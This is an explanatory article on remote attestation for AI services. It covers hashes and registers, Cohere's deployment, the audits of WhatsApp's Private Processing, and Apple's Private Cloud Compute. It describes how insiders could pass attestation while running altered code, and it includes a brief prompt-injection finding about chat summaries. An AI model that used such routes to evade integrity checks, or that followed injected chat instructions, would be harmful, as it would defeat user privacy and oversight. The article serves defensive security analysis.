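# What a passed attestation proves about an AI system's behavior and what it does not

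## How remote attestation works and what a pass means

In remote attestation, a computer gives a distant party signed evidence of the software it loaded. The distant party compares this evidence with what it expected, then decides whether to trust the computer with data such as a medical record or a prompt for a language model. The idea predates today's AI services. Many personal computers carry a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that records what the machine loads as it boots. Osborn and Challener (2013) described how the chip keeps that record.

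AI companies have adopted remote attestation because a customer who sends text to a model in someone else's data center cannot see which program receives it. Attestation can considerably reduce that uncertainty, but whether the intended system is running is a separate question from whether that system behaves safely.

### Hashes, registers and protected machines

The basic tool is the hash, a short string that a public procedure computes from a file of any size. The procedure SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into 64 hexadecimal digits that begin 2cf24dba. For "Hello", with a capital, the digits begin 185f8db3. A language model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, may fill a hundred gigabytes, but their hash is also 64 digits long. Anyone with the same file gets the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches. Changing even one bit of a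 file produces a hash with no resemblance to the original, so comparing hashes doesn't show how similar two files are. A measurement is a hash of code or data that a machine records to report later.

The record needs a place that ordinary software cannot overwrite. In a TPM, that place is a set of platform configuration registers (PCRs). As Osborn and Challener explain, software cannot write a value into a PCR directly. It sends the chip a register number and a hash, and the chip replaces the old content by this rule:

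$$\text{new} = H(\text{old} \parallel H(\text{component}))$$

Here *H* is the hash function and ∥ joins two strings end to end. One register can represent a long sequence of components and their order, because firmware followed by kernel gives a different value from kernel followed by firmware. The calculation cannot be reversed, so nobody can remove a measurement, as Arthur and Challener point out in *Platform Configuration Registers*. If a machine measures a malicious program before running it, as the design requires, the program can add entries to the register afterwards. It cannot restore the value that an innocent sequence would have produced unless the machine restarts, which resets the record.

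AI services rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a machine that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its operator, and that can produce attestations. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP each shield a whole virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. Recent NVIDIA GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, also have a confidential mode.

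TDX has one register (MRTD) for measurements of the initial build and four "run-time" registers (RTMRs), which a patch on the Linux kernel mailing list (2025) likens to the PCRs of a TPM. Intel's September 2025 specification describes MRTD as a hash that accumulates while the host builds the virtual machine, and an RTMR as a register that can change while the machine runs. Despite its name, an RTMR changes only when software inside the virtual machine submits a new measurement, so a change that no program reports does not alter the register.

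### The parties and the three tests

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines the role names that most later work uses. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence against a policy. The relying party acts on the verdict, for example by sending its data or refusing to connect. One program can fill more than one of these roles. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the chip, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements that the verifier expects.

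The hardware signs an attestation report, which contains the measurements and related facts such as firmware versions. It signs with a private key that stays inside the hardware, and the manufacturer has certified the matching public key. A verifier with the manufacturer's root certificate can then tell a genuine report from one that a program made up.

Remote attestation must also rule out old reports. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020), a student literature review, describes a device infected by an attacker that answers a check with a response recorded before the infection. The usual defense is a nonce, a fresh random value that the checking party sends and the attester must include in the signed report.

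*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) reduces appraisal to three tests: the signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificates, the measurement matches a trusted reference, and the nonce is fresh. A passed attestation is a report whose signature is valid and whose contents meet the checking party's policy. How much a pass proves depends on that policy, which may require an exact match for one hash, accept any hash from a list, or set only a minimum firmware version.

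### One attestation from boot to decision

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, describes a working system of its own in its documentation page *Remote Attestation*. The service, Model Vault Encrypted, runs models in TEEs on AMD or Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs.

When the virtual machine starts, each stage measures the next before handing over control. Birkholz and colleagues call this layered attestation. In their example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel could then measure an application. Intel hardware stores these measurements in separate registers, which Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists. MRTD covers the virtual firmware that launches the machine, and RTMR0 covers the firmware and its configuration. RTMR1 and RTMR2 cover the kernel, the boot parameters and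 parts of the operating system. RTMR3 is for the workload, such as the programs that run the model and their configuration.

During startup the virtual machine also generates a pair of encryption keys. It keeps the private key in the TEE's protected memory and puts the public key in a data field of the attestation report, under the same signature as the measurements. Including the public key ties the report to a connection.

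The customer runs Cohere's proxy program on its own premises. On AMD hardware, the proxy sends the virtual machine a nonce and gets back the report and the public key. It checks the report against AMD's certificates and passes the GPU's evidence to an NVIDIA service, which compares the GPU's firmware and driver with reference values signed by NVIDIA. It also confirms that the measurements match the approved policy, that the key it received is the one in the report, and that the report contains the nonce it sent. The proxy encrypts the customer's prompt to that key and sends it only after all these checks pass. If any check fails, the proxy refuses the connection and the customer's data stays on the premises.

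In RFC 9334's terms, the virtual machine is the attester and the proxy is both the relying party and the verifier, except that NVIDIA's service is the verifier for the GPU. RFC 9334 calls this arrangement the background-check model, after an employer who makes inquiries about an applicant. On Intel hardware, Cohere uses the passport model instead. Intel Trust Authority appraises the evidence and issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes, which the proxy inspects. The customer then depends on Intel to run this service as well as to make the chip.

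Cohere also shows customers a green shield in its web application but warns them not to rely on it. Nothing connects the display to the machine that served a particular request. The protection comes from the proxy's check of the key.

After a pass, the customer knows that certain fingerprints match, but not whether the matching code deserves trust. Cohere acknowledges that whatever runs inside the TEE can read the customer's text. It addresses this by publishing the source and making the build reproducible, so that an outsider can compile it and get the same measurements. Without this or a similar check, a reference value is just a number the operator chose, even if the operator also publishes it in a transparency log, a public record of the measurements it has released for use.

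The nonce establishes that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce, but Birkholz and colleagues note that the values inside may be much older, for instance measurements that the machine took at boot and stored until someone asked for them. Cohere writes that its frequent checks mean the result "reflects the environment's current state". That is true of the register contents and the key, but if something in memory has changed without a new measurement, the newly signed report still contains the old measurement.

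### A changed prompt and a changed weight

A small example shows what the register can and cannot register. Take a server with a single register that starts at zero. It measures its firmware *F*, kernel *K*, inference code *C* (the program that runs the model) and weights *W*, in that order:

$$R_1 = H(0 \parallel H(F))$$
$$R_2 = H(R_1 \parallel H(K))$$
$$R_3 = H(R_2 \parallel H(C))$$
$$R_4 = H(R_3 \parallel H(W))$$

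Once the server is ready, the operator sends it a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before every user's message. On Monday the prompt tells the assistant not to give investment advice, and on Tuesday the operator replaces it with one that tells the assistant to recommend the operator's own fund. Neither prompt appears in any of the four equations. A client that runs the check on both days therefore receives the same *R*₄, with a valid signature and a fresh nonce each time, but gets very different answers to a question about its savings. The prompt is unmeasured state, meaning that it affects the system's behavior but is not included in any measurement.

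The hardware allows the server to hash the prompt too and extend the register once more, which would reveal Tuesday's change. Several designs do something similar. Bicakci's system for assessing grant applications measures the scoring rubric and the prompt template together with the weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a signed statement that links the model, the inputs and a fixed system prompt to each output. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a review draft from the research organization MITRE and two companies, want operators to hash system prompts, filter rules and safety policies as they load. They advise developers to keep these in separate files, because a rule in the source code shares one hash with everything else in the container image.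 Every edit to the prompt then requires a new reference value, which may be a nuisance for an operator who edits it weekly.

If the prompt stays the same but the last bit of one weight among many billions changes, *H*(*W*) comes out entirely different. *R*₄ then changes too, and the client refuses to connect. Yet the model's answers may all stay the same. A language model computes a score for each possible next word or word fragment, and at its most predictable setting it picks the one with the highest score. If the highest score is well ahead of the rest, a tiny change in the scores cannot change which one is picked. Storing the same weights in a different order within the file also produces a new hash, though it has no effect on the model at all.

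Tiny numerical differences sometimes affect a model's output. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving mathematically which computation a model provider ran, notes that a model in ordinary low-precision arithmetic diverges from an integer version of itself on long texts and where two candidates nearly tie. A one-bit change might therefore alter the output for some inputs, but the hash can't be used to determine whether it does.

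Comparing hashes therefore cannot establish whether two systems behave the same or differently. Refusing on a mismatch is still sensible, because the client cannot tell whether a stray bit or retraining changed the hash.

The example did not explain how the weights get into the register, which is difficult. Spina and colleagues point out that hashing a file of more than 100 gigabytes at boot takes unacceptably long. They propose encrypting the weights so that decryption fails if anyone has altered the file, and recording the resulting digest as evidence. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the machine hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result for every later answer.

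*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a design in which the model is secret and the server program is open source. The hardware attests to the server program, the program hashes the weights it has loaded, and the hash goes into the evidence. Clients trust the hash because they can read the program that computed it. The signature would still be valid if that program had a fault, or if its author had written it to report one file's hash while loading another.

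### Behavior as a function

The same point can take a more general form. Write an answer *y* as

$$y = f(W, C, S, P, x, T, r)$$

where *W* is the weights, *C* the code (firmware and kernel included), *S* the settings, *P* the system prompt, *x* the user's input, *T* whatever comes back from tools such as a search engine, and *r* the random numbers with which the server picks among likely words. A pass fixes the arguments that the machine hashed and no others. In the example these are *W* and *C*. If the approved versions are *W*₀ and *C*₀, the client has learned that its answers come from

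$$g(S, P, x, T, r) = f(W_0, C_0, S, P, x, T, r)$$

and *g* still has five free arguments. The operator controls at least two of them, the settings and the prompt. Strangers may control a third, if the model reads web pages.

Even *C* may be less fixed than the notation implies. Much of the software for running models is written in Python, which can fetch and load more code while it runs. Spina and colleagues warn that the Linux mechanism that hashes files as they load may miss such scripts. Retrieved documents pose a similar problem. Spina and colleagues' draft proposes a signed list of approved data sources, with hashes of document collections where possible. If the list gives only a database's address, the documents the model retrieves from it can still change.

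Fixed code can, however, restrict the unhashed arguments. If *C*₀ contains a rule that the server accepts only prompts with a certain signature, a pass rules out every prompt without that signature, provided the rule works. Cohere's measured container policy is a similar restriction, meant to let only approved containers and processes run. Someone who reads the source code can therefore sometimes learn more from a pass than the list of hashes would suggest, though reading the code for a large inference stack is a lot of work.

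Suppose the machine hashed everything except the user's input and the random numbers. The client would then know exactly which function the machine was running, but not what outputs that function gives. Learning those requires running the model on many inputs and looking at the results, or studying the model in some other way. Bicakci writes that in grant assessment, a poorly trained model applied consistently gives attestable but poor evaluations, and that if the rubric is flawed, attestation shows only that the flawed rubric was used.

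### Six claims

People who say that an AI system "passed attestation" may have any of six claims in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The hardware is genuine. A valid signature under the certificates of AMD, Intel or NVIDIA supports this.
2. The machine loaded the listed software. The measurements support this if they match reference values, and the claim becomes informative once someone can connect those values to source code.
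3. The machine loaded the listed weights and settings. This needs a hash of the weights and of each relevant setting in the evidence. A report that covers only the operating system and the server program is silent on it, and where the server computes the hash, the claim also depends on the server's code being honest.
4. The system is still unchanged now. Load-time attestation, which covers what the machine loaded at the start, does not reach this far. Spina and colleagues list what can follow a clean boot: unauthorized code, a compromised kernel, a program that begins to send data out. The interval between the check and the reliance on its result is the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Runtime attestation, by repeated checks or a record of execution, tries to shorten it.
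5. This answer came from that system. A key inside the TEE has to encrypt the connection or sign the answer, and the report has to vouch for that key. Otherwise an operator could attest one machine and answer from another.
6. The system behaves as stated. Attestation alone does not support this claim, for the reasons that the function *g* makes plain.

These claims are not cumulative, so evidence for one may not support another. *AEX* (2026), a scheme in which an AI service signs the link between a request and its answer, supplies evidence about where an answer came from without using a TEE. Its specification disclaims any proof of the exact weights, the absence of hidden prompts, or the truth of the answer. If the signer is dishonest, the signature proves only that this signer signed. Conversely, a customer may have excellent evidence about the weights on a machine but none that the machine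 produced the text they received.

### The hardware assumption

Any support a TEE attestation gives these claims depends on the assumption that the hardware isolates what it is supposed to isolate and that its signing keys remain secret. *FlashProve-Next* describes this as dependence on the chip vendor's root keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or power use. According to Birkholz and colleagues, anyone who compromises the keys, or the factory process that installs them, can forge evidence. Attacks have broken this assumption on commercial processors.

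Physical access makes the problem worse. Banks and colleagues found that attestation protocols for small connected devices commonly ignore physical attackers, because defending against them is infeasible in most settings. Birkholz and colleagues note that an organization may reasonably trust a device on its own premises and distrust the same device in someone else's hands. Customers of an AI service are nearly always in the second position, because the machine is in a building owned by the AI company or its cloud provider. The customer usually wanted to check the conduct of those same two companies.

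## The WhatsApp audit: valid attestations from systems that could be compromised

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, encrypts messages between users' phones, so Meta's servers cannot read them. Summarizing a group chat with a language model conflicts with this protection, because the model needs the plain text and usually runs on a server. In April 2025, Meta announced Private Processing, an optional service that runs the model inside TEEs. Meta says that neither it nor anyone else can access the messages there.

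Two security firms examined the service before its launch and found several ways for a Meta insider to run other code on the server, or impersonate it, and still pass the phone's attestation check. Nearly all of these findings concern whether the intended system is running. Even if someone had been copying the chats, the summaries could have been accurate and harmless.

### What Meta promises and what the phone checks

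Meta sets three main requirements for the service. No other system, including Meta's own, may access the messages in transit or during processing. Any attempt to weaken this protection must make the system stop working or be publicly discoverable. Outside researchers must be able to audit what the service does. Meta also wants the service to lose access to the messages when a session ends, and to prevent attackers from targeting one user without attacking the whole system.

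When a user asks for a summary, the phone obtains an anonymous token, which shows that the request comes from a real WhatsApp app without identifying the user. It sends the request through a relay run by another company, Fastly, to hide the phone's network address from Meta. The phone then opens an encrypted connection to a virtual machine called the Orchestrator, which runs on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP. The Orchestrator sends the messages to a second virtual machine, where a model writes the summary, and then sends the summary to a third, where another model checks it against Meta's standards.

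*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how the phone checks the Orchestrator. During connection setup, the Orchestrator sends a self-signed certificate, which an ordinary web browser would reject. The certificate contains an AMD attestation report with a hash of the certificate's public key, and the phone checks the signature and the key much as Cohere's proxy does.

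The app requires a proof, signed by the internet company Cloudflare, that the software's measurement is in a transparency log, rather than comparing the measurement with a fixed reference value stored in the app. If any step of the check fails, the app closes the connection without sending messages. The Orchestrator checks the other two virtual machines in the same way, so the phone relies on the Orchestrator's code to verify them. A pass proves to the phone only that Meta has put the code on record for researchers to inspect.

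### Two reviews and one later blog post

Six Trail of Bits consultants reviewed the system from 3 to 28 February 2025. They spent two engineer-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the application code, 12 in total. They had the source code, the internal documentation and access to deployed machines, and they assumed an attacker who works at Meta and can physically reach the servers. They did not attempt physical attacks or review AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware.

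They reported 28 findings: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. In April and May they returned to check Meta's fixes. By the final version of the report, dated 26 August 2025, Meta had resolved 16 findings and partly resolved four. The remaining eight are all low severity or informational, and Meta explained why it left them unresolved. One of them concerns the length of the encrypted answer, which anyone watching the network can see. Meta engineers could train a model to write unusually long summaries whenever a chat contains certain words, so that the length reveals which chats contain them. Meta replied that this attack would have to be sophisticated, would reveal little and would not let the attacker identify the users.

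Hess and colleagues also state that they found no indication that user data was available to Meta during processing. This statement is about the system as Meta had built it, so it is compatible with the eight high-severity findings, which describe what a malicious insider could have done to that system.

The other firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on the service in the first half of 2025, nearly twice as many as the first firm. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025) reports 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, had work planned on one more, and accepted the risk of the other four.

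Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, a blog post of 7 April 2026, covers four of the findings for a wider audience. It includes no newer tests and repeats the fix counts from August 2025. Its introduction credits Meta with patching all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, which is a little generous because Meta had only partly resolved two of the high-severity findings. One was that the phone could not distinguish Meta's chips from anyone else's, and the other was that outsiders could not rebuild the software from source.

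### Environment variables loaded after the measurement (TOB-WAPI-13)

When one of Meta's virtual machines starts, the host computer gives it a virtual disk with configuration files, certificates and Cloudflare's proofs. One of these files set environment variables, which are named values that Linux passes to a program when it starts. Most are harmless, but some make Linux load extra code into the program, so anyone who could edit the file could make the machine run code of their choice. Hess and colleagues found that this code would run with full administrative rights and could replace the main service with a copy that leaks messages.

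The phone would not have detected the attack. The measurement covered the virtual machine's approved image, which the attacker did not need to change, and no measurement covered the extra disk. AMD's signature would have been valid, and Cloudflare's proof would have matched. The encryption key would also have matched, because the substitute program would have run inside the same virtual machine that held the key.

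This breaks one of the six claims that a pass might support, that the system is still unchanged, because foreign code could take over before the first user connected. This was possible because the evidence did not cover a relevant setting. The claim that the answer came from the attested machine is still true. Unmeasured state could replace the program here, whereas in the earlier example of a server with a new system prompt it changed only the answers.

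The virtual machine now accepts only a fixed set of variables, with values of at most 50 letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. Meta still leaves the file itself out of the measurement, but the code that enforces these limits is part of the measured image. A pass is therefore now also evidence that the limits apply to the unmeasured file, provided the code works. Trail of Bits instead mentions an explicit check for dangerous variables. The fixed set described in the 2025 review is the stronger protection, because a list of forbidden variables blocks only those that someone thought to include.

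### Hardware tables that the measurement left out (TOB-WAPI-17)

An operating system gets its description of the hardware from tables in a format called ACPI. These tables can also contain short programs, which the kernel runs as it sets up each device. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor (the host software that runs the virtual machine) supplies the tables. SEV-SNP is meant to keep the hypervisor out of the virtual machine's memory, but the kernel was running programs that the hypervisor had written.

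Hess and colleagues tested this on Meta's system. They wrote a table for a nonexistent device, with a startup routine that put a recognizable number at a chosen memory address. After the virtual machine booted, they found the number there. An attacker could use the same method to read messages or encryption keys. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the virtual machine's own kernel does the reading and writing.

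SEV-SNP's launch measurement covers the memory that the virtual machine starts with, but the tables arrive afterwards through a separate channel. A phone would therefore have received a genuine report with the approved measurement. The listed firmware and kernel would have loaded, but so would an unlisted program. The claim that the machine loaded the listed software is then false, at least if we take the list to be complete.

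Meta replaced the bootloader with one based on the open-source Project Oak. The launch measurement now includes the tables' expected hash, and the bootloader checks the actual tables against it. An attacker who changes only the tables fails this check. Changing the expected hash as well would change the measurement, and the phone would refuse to connect.

Services other than Meta's could have the same gap if they boot confidential virtual machines in the usual way. When AMD learned of the problem, it recommended adding a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip described earlier, so that the boot process would measure the tables.

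### Patch levels that the firmware reported about itself (TOB-WAPI-8)

On an AMD chip, a small separate processor measures the virtual machine and signs the report. Researchers have found security holes in this processor's firmware, and AMD issues patches for them. A phone therefore needs to check which patches the chip has.

AMD makes the signing key depend on the firmware version. Bakos Lang and colleagues explain that the chip derives the key from a built-in secret and the version numbers. AMD can compute the matching public key, and it issues a certificate that states the version. Firmware at patch level 3, for example, can derive the keys for levels 1 to 3 but not for level 4.

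The phone thus received the patch level twice, once in AMD's certificate and once in the attestation report, where the firmware fills in the number. The WhatsApp app used only the number in the report. An attacker who controls firmware at level 1 could write "level 4" in the report, add the measurement of the approved software, and sign the report with the level 1 key. The phone would receive a report with a valid signature, an up-to-date patch level and an approved measurement. The attached certificate lists level 1, but the app never compared the two numbers.

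Compromised firmware undermines the claim that the hardware is genuine. AMD did make the chip, but the part that AMD vouches for no longer works as AMD intended. The other claims then lose their support too. For the environment variables and the hardware tables, the measurement was accurate but incomplete. When the firmware is compromised, the measurement may be fabricated, and the approved software may never have run.

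Meta's app now compares the report's version numbers with those in the certificate, a check NCC Group also reported missing, and enforces minimum patch levels. The fix depends on attackers not obtaining the keys for higher levels. Hess and colleagues note that researchers extracted keys for arbitrary versions from AMD's Zen 3 processors by disturbing the supply voltage. They advised Meta to use only Zen 4 or later, for which nobody had yet published such an attack.

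### Reports without a nonce (TOB-WAPI-7)

WhatsApp's attestation reports contained no nonce, so the same key and report could serve any number of connections. Someone who stole the matching private key once could keep presenting the old report from an ordinary computer with no TEE.

Hess and colleagues describe a scenario in which Meta engineers buy their own AMD processor, start the genuine WhatsApp software on it and extract the key by a physical attack. They then place a computer inside Meta's network that responds to users' phones using the stolen key. Such attacks can be unreliable, and some need millions of attempts, so they are far easier on a workbench than on a guarded production server, and without a nonce one success is enough.

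The phone would have received an authentic report about a real AMD chip that had loaded the right software. Everything in the report was true when the chip signed it, but the report would not have proved that this answer came from that system.

Trail of Bits writes that the attacker could run the fake server anywhere in the world, which seems too strong for WhatsApp. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that the phone also encrypts its traffic to a key belonging to Meta's gateway, so a successful connection shows that Meta's infrastructure was at least involved. An outsider with a stolen attestation key would still need some access to that infrastructure. But an insider may already have that access, and Private Processing is supposed to guard against insiders too.

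The fix uses a random number that every phone already sends at the start of an encrypted connection. The server now includes that number in the attestation report, and the phone rejects any report that does not contain the number it sent.

A nonce does not stop an attacker who still controls a compromised chip, because the attacker can have it sign new reports. Signing keys from broken AMD chips are available online, and the phone did not check whose chip had signed the report. Meta now publishes fingerprints of its chips' certificates in a Cloudflare log. Hess and colleagues consider this finding only partly resolved, because an entry in the log does not show that the chip has not been compromised.

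### What NCC Group found about attestation and prompts

Besides the missing version comparison, Bakos Lang and colleagues reported missing configuration parameters in the attestation report, a way to bypass the check of the transparency proof, and possible confusion between types of virtual machine. One of their three most notable findings was that the transparency proofs never expired. An attacker could have run an old version of the software with a known vulnerability, and phones would have kept accepting it because it had once been logged.

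A nonce does not help with this, because a chip can sign a new report about a year-old program. Trail of Bits had found the same gap but rated it informational. This difference in ratings suggests some caution when comparing audits by how many severe findings they report. Proofs for virtual machine images now expire after three weeks.

The log also contains hashes of the service's prompts. NCC Group read the prompts for long chats, short chats and the model that checks the summaries. It judged all of them fit for their tasks and saw no sign that any was open to subtle manipulation, beyond the usual variability of language models. This review is evidence about behavior, and the hashes can show whether the service still uses the prompts that NCC Group read.

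Approved prompts do not guarantee good behavior either. NCC Group reported that a participant in a chat could write a message containing instructions for the model, a technique called prompt injection. If the model followed them and put a web address in the summary, the user could lose private information. The system would then be running the intended programs, prompts and weights but would not be behaving as stated. Trail of Bits had excluded prompt injection by malicious users from its review.

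The hashing of the prompts had a weakness of its own. Hess and colleagues found that Meta hashed each file in a folder and then hashed the results together in alphabetical order of the filenames, but left out the names themselves. For a folder with a long-chat prompt *L* and a short-chat prompt *S*, the entry in the log was

$$D = H(H(L) \parallel H(S))$$

Now suppose someone renames the file containing *L* to "ignored" and gives its old name to the file containing *S*. The alphabetical order is the same, so *D* is the same, but the service uses the short-chat prompt for long chats. The hash matches even though the machine did not load the listed settings.

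Hess and colleagues rated this issue low severity. Their tables list it as unresolved, but their executive summary counts it as resolved. Meta answered that such files cannot introduce unmeasured code and that its code reviews and access controls make the attack harder. The point about code does not address a swapped prompt, so the user's only protection against one is Meta's internal controls.

### Were these deployment errors?

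Trail of Bits concludes that the problems were gaps in implementation and deployment, and that the TEE model is not fundamentally flawed. The four fixes largely support this view because none of them required a different chip. AMD's certificate already contained the true patch level, and the attestation report already had room for a nonce. Meta could add the hash of the hardware tables to the launch measurement and restrict the environment variables in software.

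The view fits some of the other findings less well. Meta wanted protection from insiders with physical access to the servers, but Hess and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP does not defend against advanced physical attacks. Meta cannot fix this by writing better code. They recommend locked enclosures, tamper-evident seals and records of who has handled each processor. A user would need evidence of these measures from a source other than the attestation report.

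Trail of Bits also expects other TEE deployments to repeat these mistakes, which suggests that they are easy to make. Much of the difficulty comes from running a general-purpose operating system inside the TEE, because it takes in a lot of data from the host machine, and any of that data may be hostile.

To be sure that everything relevant was measured, a designer would have to list everything that can enter the virtual machine after it launches and everything the phone relies on when it accepts a report. The table adds examples from the two reviews. The network interfaces come from NCC Group and the rest from Trail of Bits.

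| What the designer has to list | What the reviewers found | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| Ports between host and virtual machine | The host could use needless ports to put data into memory | The kernel allows only listed ports |
| Network interfaces | The host could add interfaces through which data might leave | Meta addressed the finding |
| GPUs | The software turned on confidential mode but never checked the GPU's attestation | The virtual machine checks it before the main service starts |
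| Launch settings of the AMD chip | The phone checked some settings but not, for example, whether the host may attach external memory devices | Partly resolved; Meta's kernel did not support the remaining settings |
| Accepted logs | The phone also accepted proofs from unmonitored test logs | The phone accepts only trusted logs |
| Failed checks | The main service started even when the check of a model or prompt file failed | The service no longer starts |

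In the last row, the check correctly detected a file that the reviewers had altered during testing. The checking program printed an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway. A complete list of inputs would not have revealed this flaw. Hess and colleagues recommend negative tests, in which a developer changes each item in turn and confirms that the machine does not boot or the phone does not connect.

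They also describe using a program to make the list less dependent on anyone's memory. The program searches the kernel's source code for places where the kernel reads data from the host. In Meta's kernel it flagged, among other things, a driver for a network switch that the virtual machine had no apparent reason to use. Developers can then remove such drivers and permit only known devices, as Intel's version of Linux for TDX does.

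Neither method proves that the list is complete. A negative test covers only the items that someone thought to change, and the search covers only the kernel. Human reviewers also miss problems. Trail of Bits had full access to the source code, but none of its 28 findings corresponds to NCC Group's finding about network interfaces.

A more practical approach is to have measured code refuse everything the service does not need, because a list of the service's needs is much shorter than a list of everything a hostile host might send. Meta's fixes for the environment variables and the ports work this way. The measured code must still be correct, and it has to let some outside data through.

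The users' messages are one example, and the time of day is another. A virtual machine ordinarily gets the time from its host, and a host that gives a false time could make an expired certificate look valid. Hess and colleagues list this among the threats to the service and advise Meta to use the time on the user's phone when it checks whether the GPU's certificate status is current.

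## Apple's and Meta's private AI clouds: what outsiders can inspect behind a hash

Trail of Bits could judge WhatsApp's server software because Meta gave the firm the source code and access to deployed machines. A user's phone has neither, and checks instead that the software's hash is on a list. Meta decides what goes on the list.

Apple has a similar arrangement for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple writes in its 2026 post *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it "retains complete control over PCC software" and that its devices trust only software it has approved. A match with a reference value therefore shows the user that Apple approved the software, but someone else has to determine whether it deserved approval. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) proposes three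 levels of transparency, which differ in whether the reviewers are the company itself, a third party or the wider community.

Apple and Meta both invite outside review. They use a transparency log so that reviewers can examine the same software that users' phones accept.

### What a transparency log adds

Without a public log, a company could build a special version of its server software for one journalist's phone, approve it and delete it afterwards. If phones accept only software with an entry in a public log, the special version needs an entry, which outsiders can notice. However, the log's operator does not examine the software, so a version that copied every message to a third party would get an entry as easily as a harmless one.

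A log is of little use if someone can quietly delete from it. Many logs therefore arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. For four entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, this last hash, the root, is

$$R = H\big(H(H(a) \parallel H(b)) \parallel H(H(c) \parallel H(d))\big)$$

The operator signs the root hash *R*. To prove that *c* is in the log, the operator sends the phone *H*(*d*) and the combined hash of *a* and *b*. The phone computes *H*(*c*), combines it with *H*(*d*), combines the result with the hash of *a* and *b*, and checks that the final hash equals *R*. For a log of a million entries, the operator would send about 20 hashes instead of two.

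Deleting or altering a log entry changes the log's root hash. An observer who saved an earlier root can ask for proof that the current log still contains every entry from the earlier log. Observers also have to compare roots with one another, because a dishonest operator could keep two logs and show different ones to different people.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the design post of June 2024, promises a log from which nobody can remove a release undetected. Meta's log is simpler and is not based on a Merkle tree, according to a footnote in *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that Meta last updated on 20 October 2026. Cloudflare gives each entry a timestamp and a consecutive number, and signs the entry. A gap in the numbers would look suspicious, but outsiders still depend more on Cloudflare's honesty, or on copies they saved themselves, than they would with a tree.

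Outsiders may also have to wait to inspect the software. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out before then. Meta may withhold software, typically for up to 90 days, if it contains security fixes that another company has disclosed to it in confidence. Meta releases a new base image for its virtual machines every week, and each image expires within weeks, so researchers might receive a withheld image only after phones have stopped accepting it. They could still find a hidden backdoor, but only after it had been used.

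### What researchers can run from Apple's cloud

A PCC node is a server with Apple's own chips that runs only programs on a list Apple has signed for that node. The Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards the node's keys, loads the list, which can't change while the node is running. According to Apple, the node also blocks programs from generating new machine code as they run. This closes much of the gap that Spina and colleagues pointed out, which is that Python can load code after the measurement.

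When someone makes a request, the phone combines the prompt with the name of the requested model and parameters for running it. It then encrypts the request so that only nodes whose attested measurements match a release in the log can read it. Apple says the attestation includes all code on the node.

Anyone can download the software images for Apple's production releases, including the operating system and applications, and compare them with the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, a post of 24 October 2024, introduced a Virtual Research Environment for running them, which needs a Mac with Apple silicon and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can use it to check the log's consistency, start a release in a virtual machine, send it requests, and modify or debug the software. The applications are the same as on a real node, but Apple had to adapt the kernel and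 the boot process for the virtual machine.

Apple publishes source code for only some components, including the program that builds and checks attestations and the one that filters the logs leaving a node. The code is under a limited-use license. For most of the system, researchers must work from machine code, which takes much longer to read.

In its 2026 post, Apple extends PCC to Google's data centers, with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For components that an attacker could use to steal user data, Apple requires evidence from at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's stolen key should not be enough to forge an attestation. Apple also keeps an append-only record of the hardware in this fleet, and promises researchers the binaries and access to live nodes in a research mode. Apple wrote that it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer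 preview period, so a pass early in that period may have meant less than the same pass later.

### Weights, prompts and settings on Apple's nodes

Apple's posts are much clearer about programs than about models. Apple writes that model assets have the same integrity protection as code, through the mechanism behind the Signed System Volume, a Mac feature that checks system files against a tree of hashes. A node should therefore detect altered weights. But Apple's promises about the log and the attestation refer to code, and the images it promises to publish contain the operating system, applications and other executables. These promises do not commit Apple to showing the phone a hash of the weights or to giving researchers the production weights. The research environment comes with what Apple calls demonstration models.

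Apple's posts don't mention system prompts. If Apple stores a system prompt inside a program, researchers can look for it in the published image. If the prompt arrives separately, as the weights may, Apple has not clearly promised to measure or publish it. The posts establish that the weights have integrity protection, but not that they are attested to the user or open to public inspection. They establish none of these things for system prompts.

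Some of a node's behavior can also change without a restart. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, captured the contents list of Apple's PCC Security Guide on 7 July 2026 (*Change record*, 2026). The list describes "runtime-configurable properties and cloud-distributed assets" that manage how a node behaves between boots. One appendix covers the programs that use configuration Apple can update at runtime.

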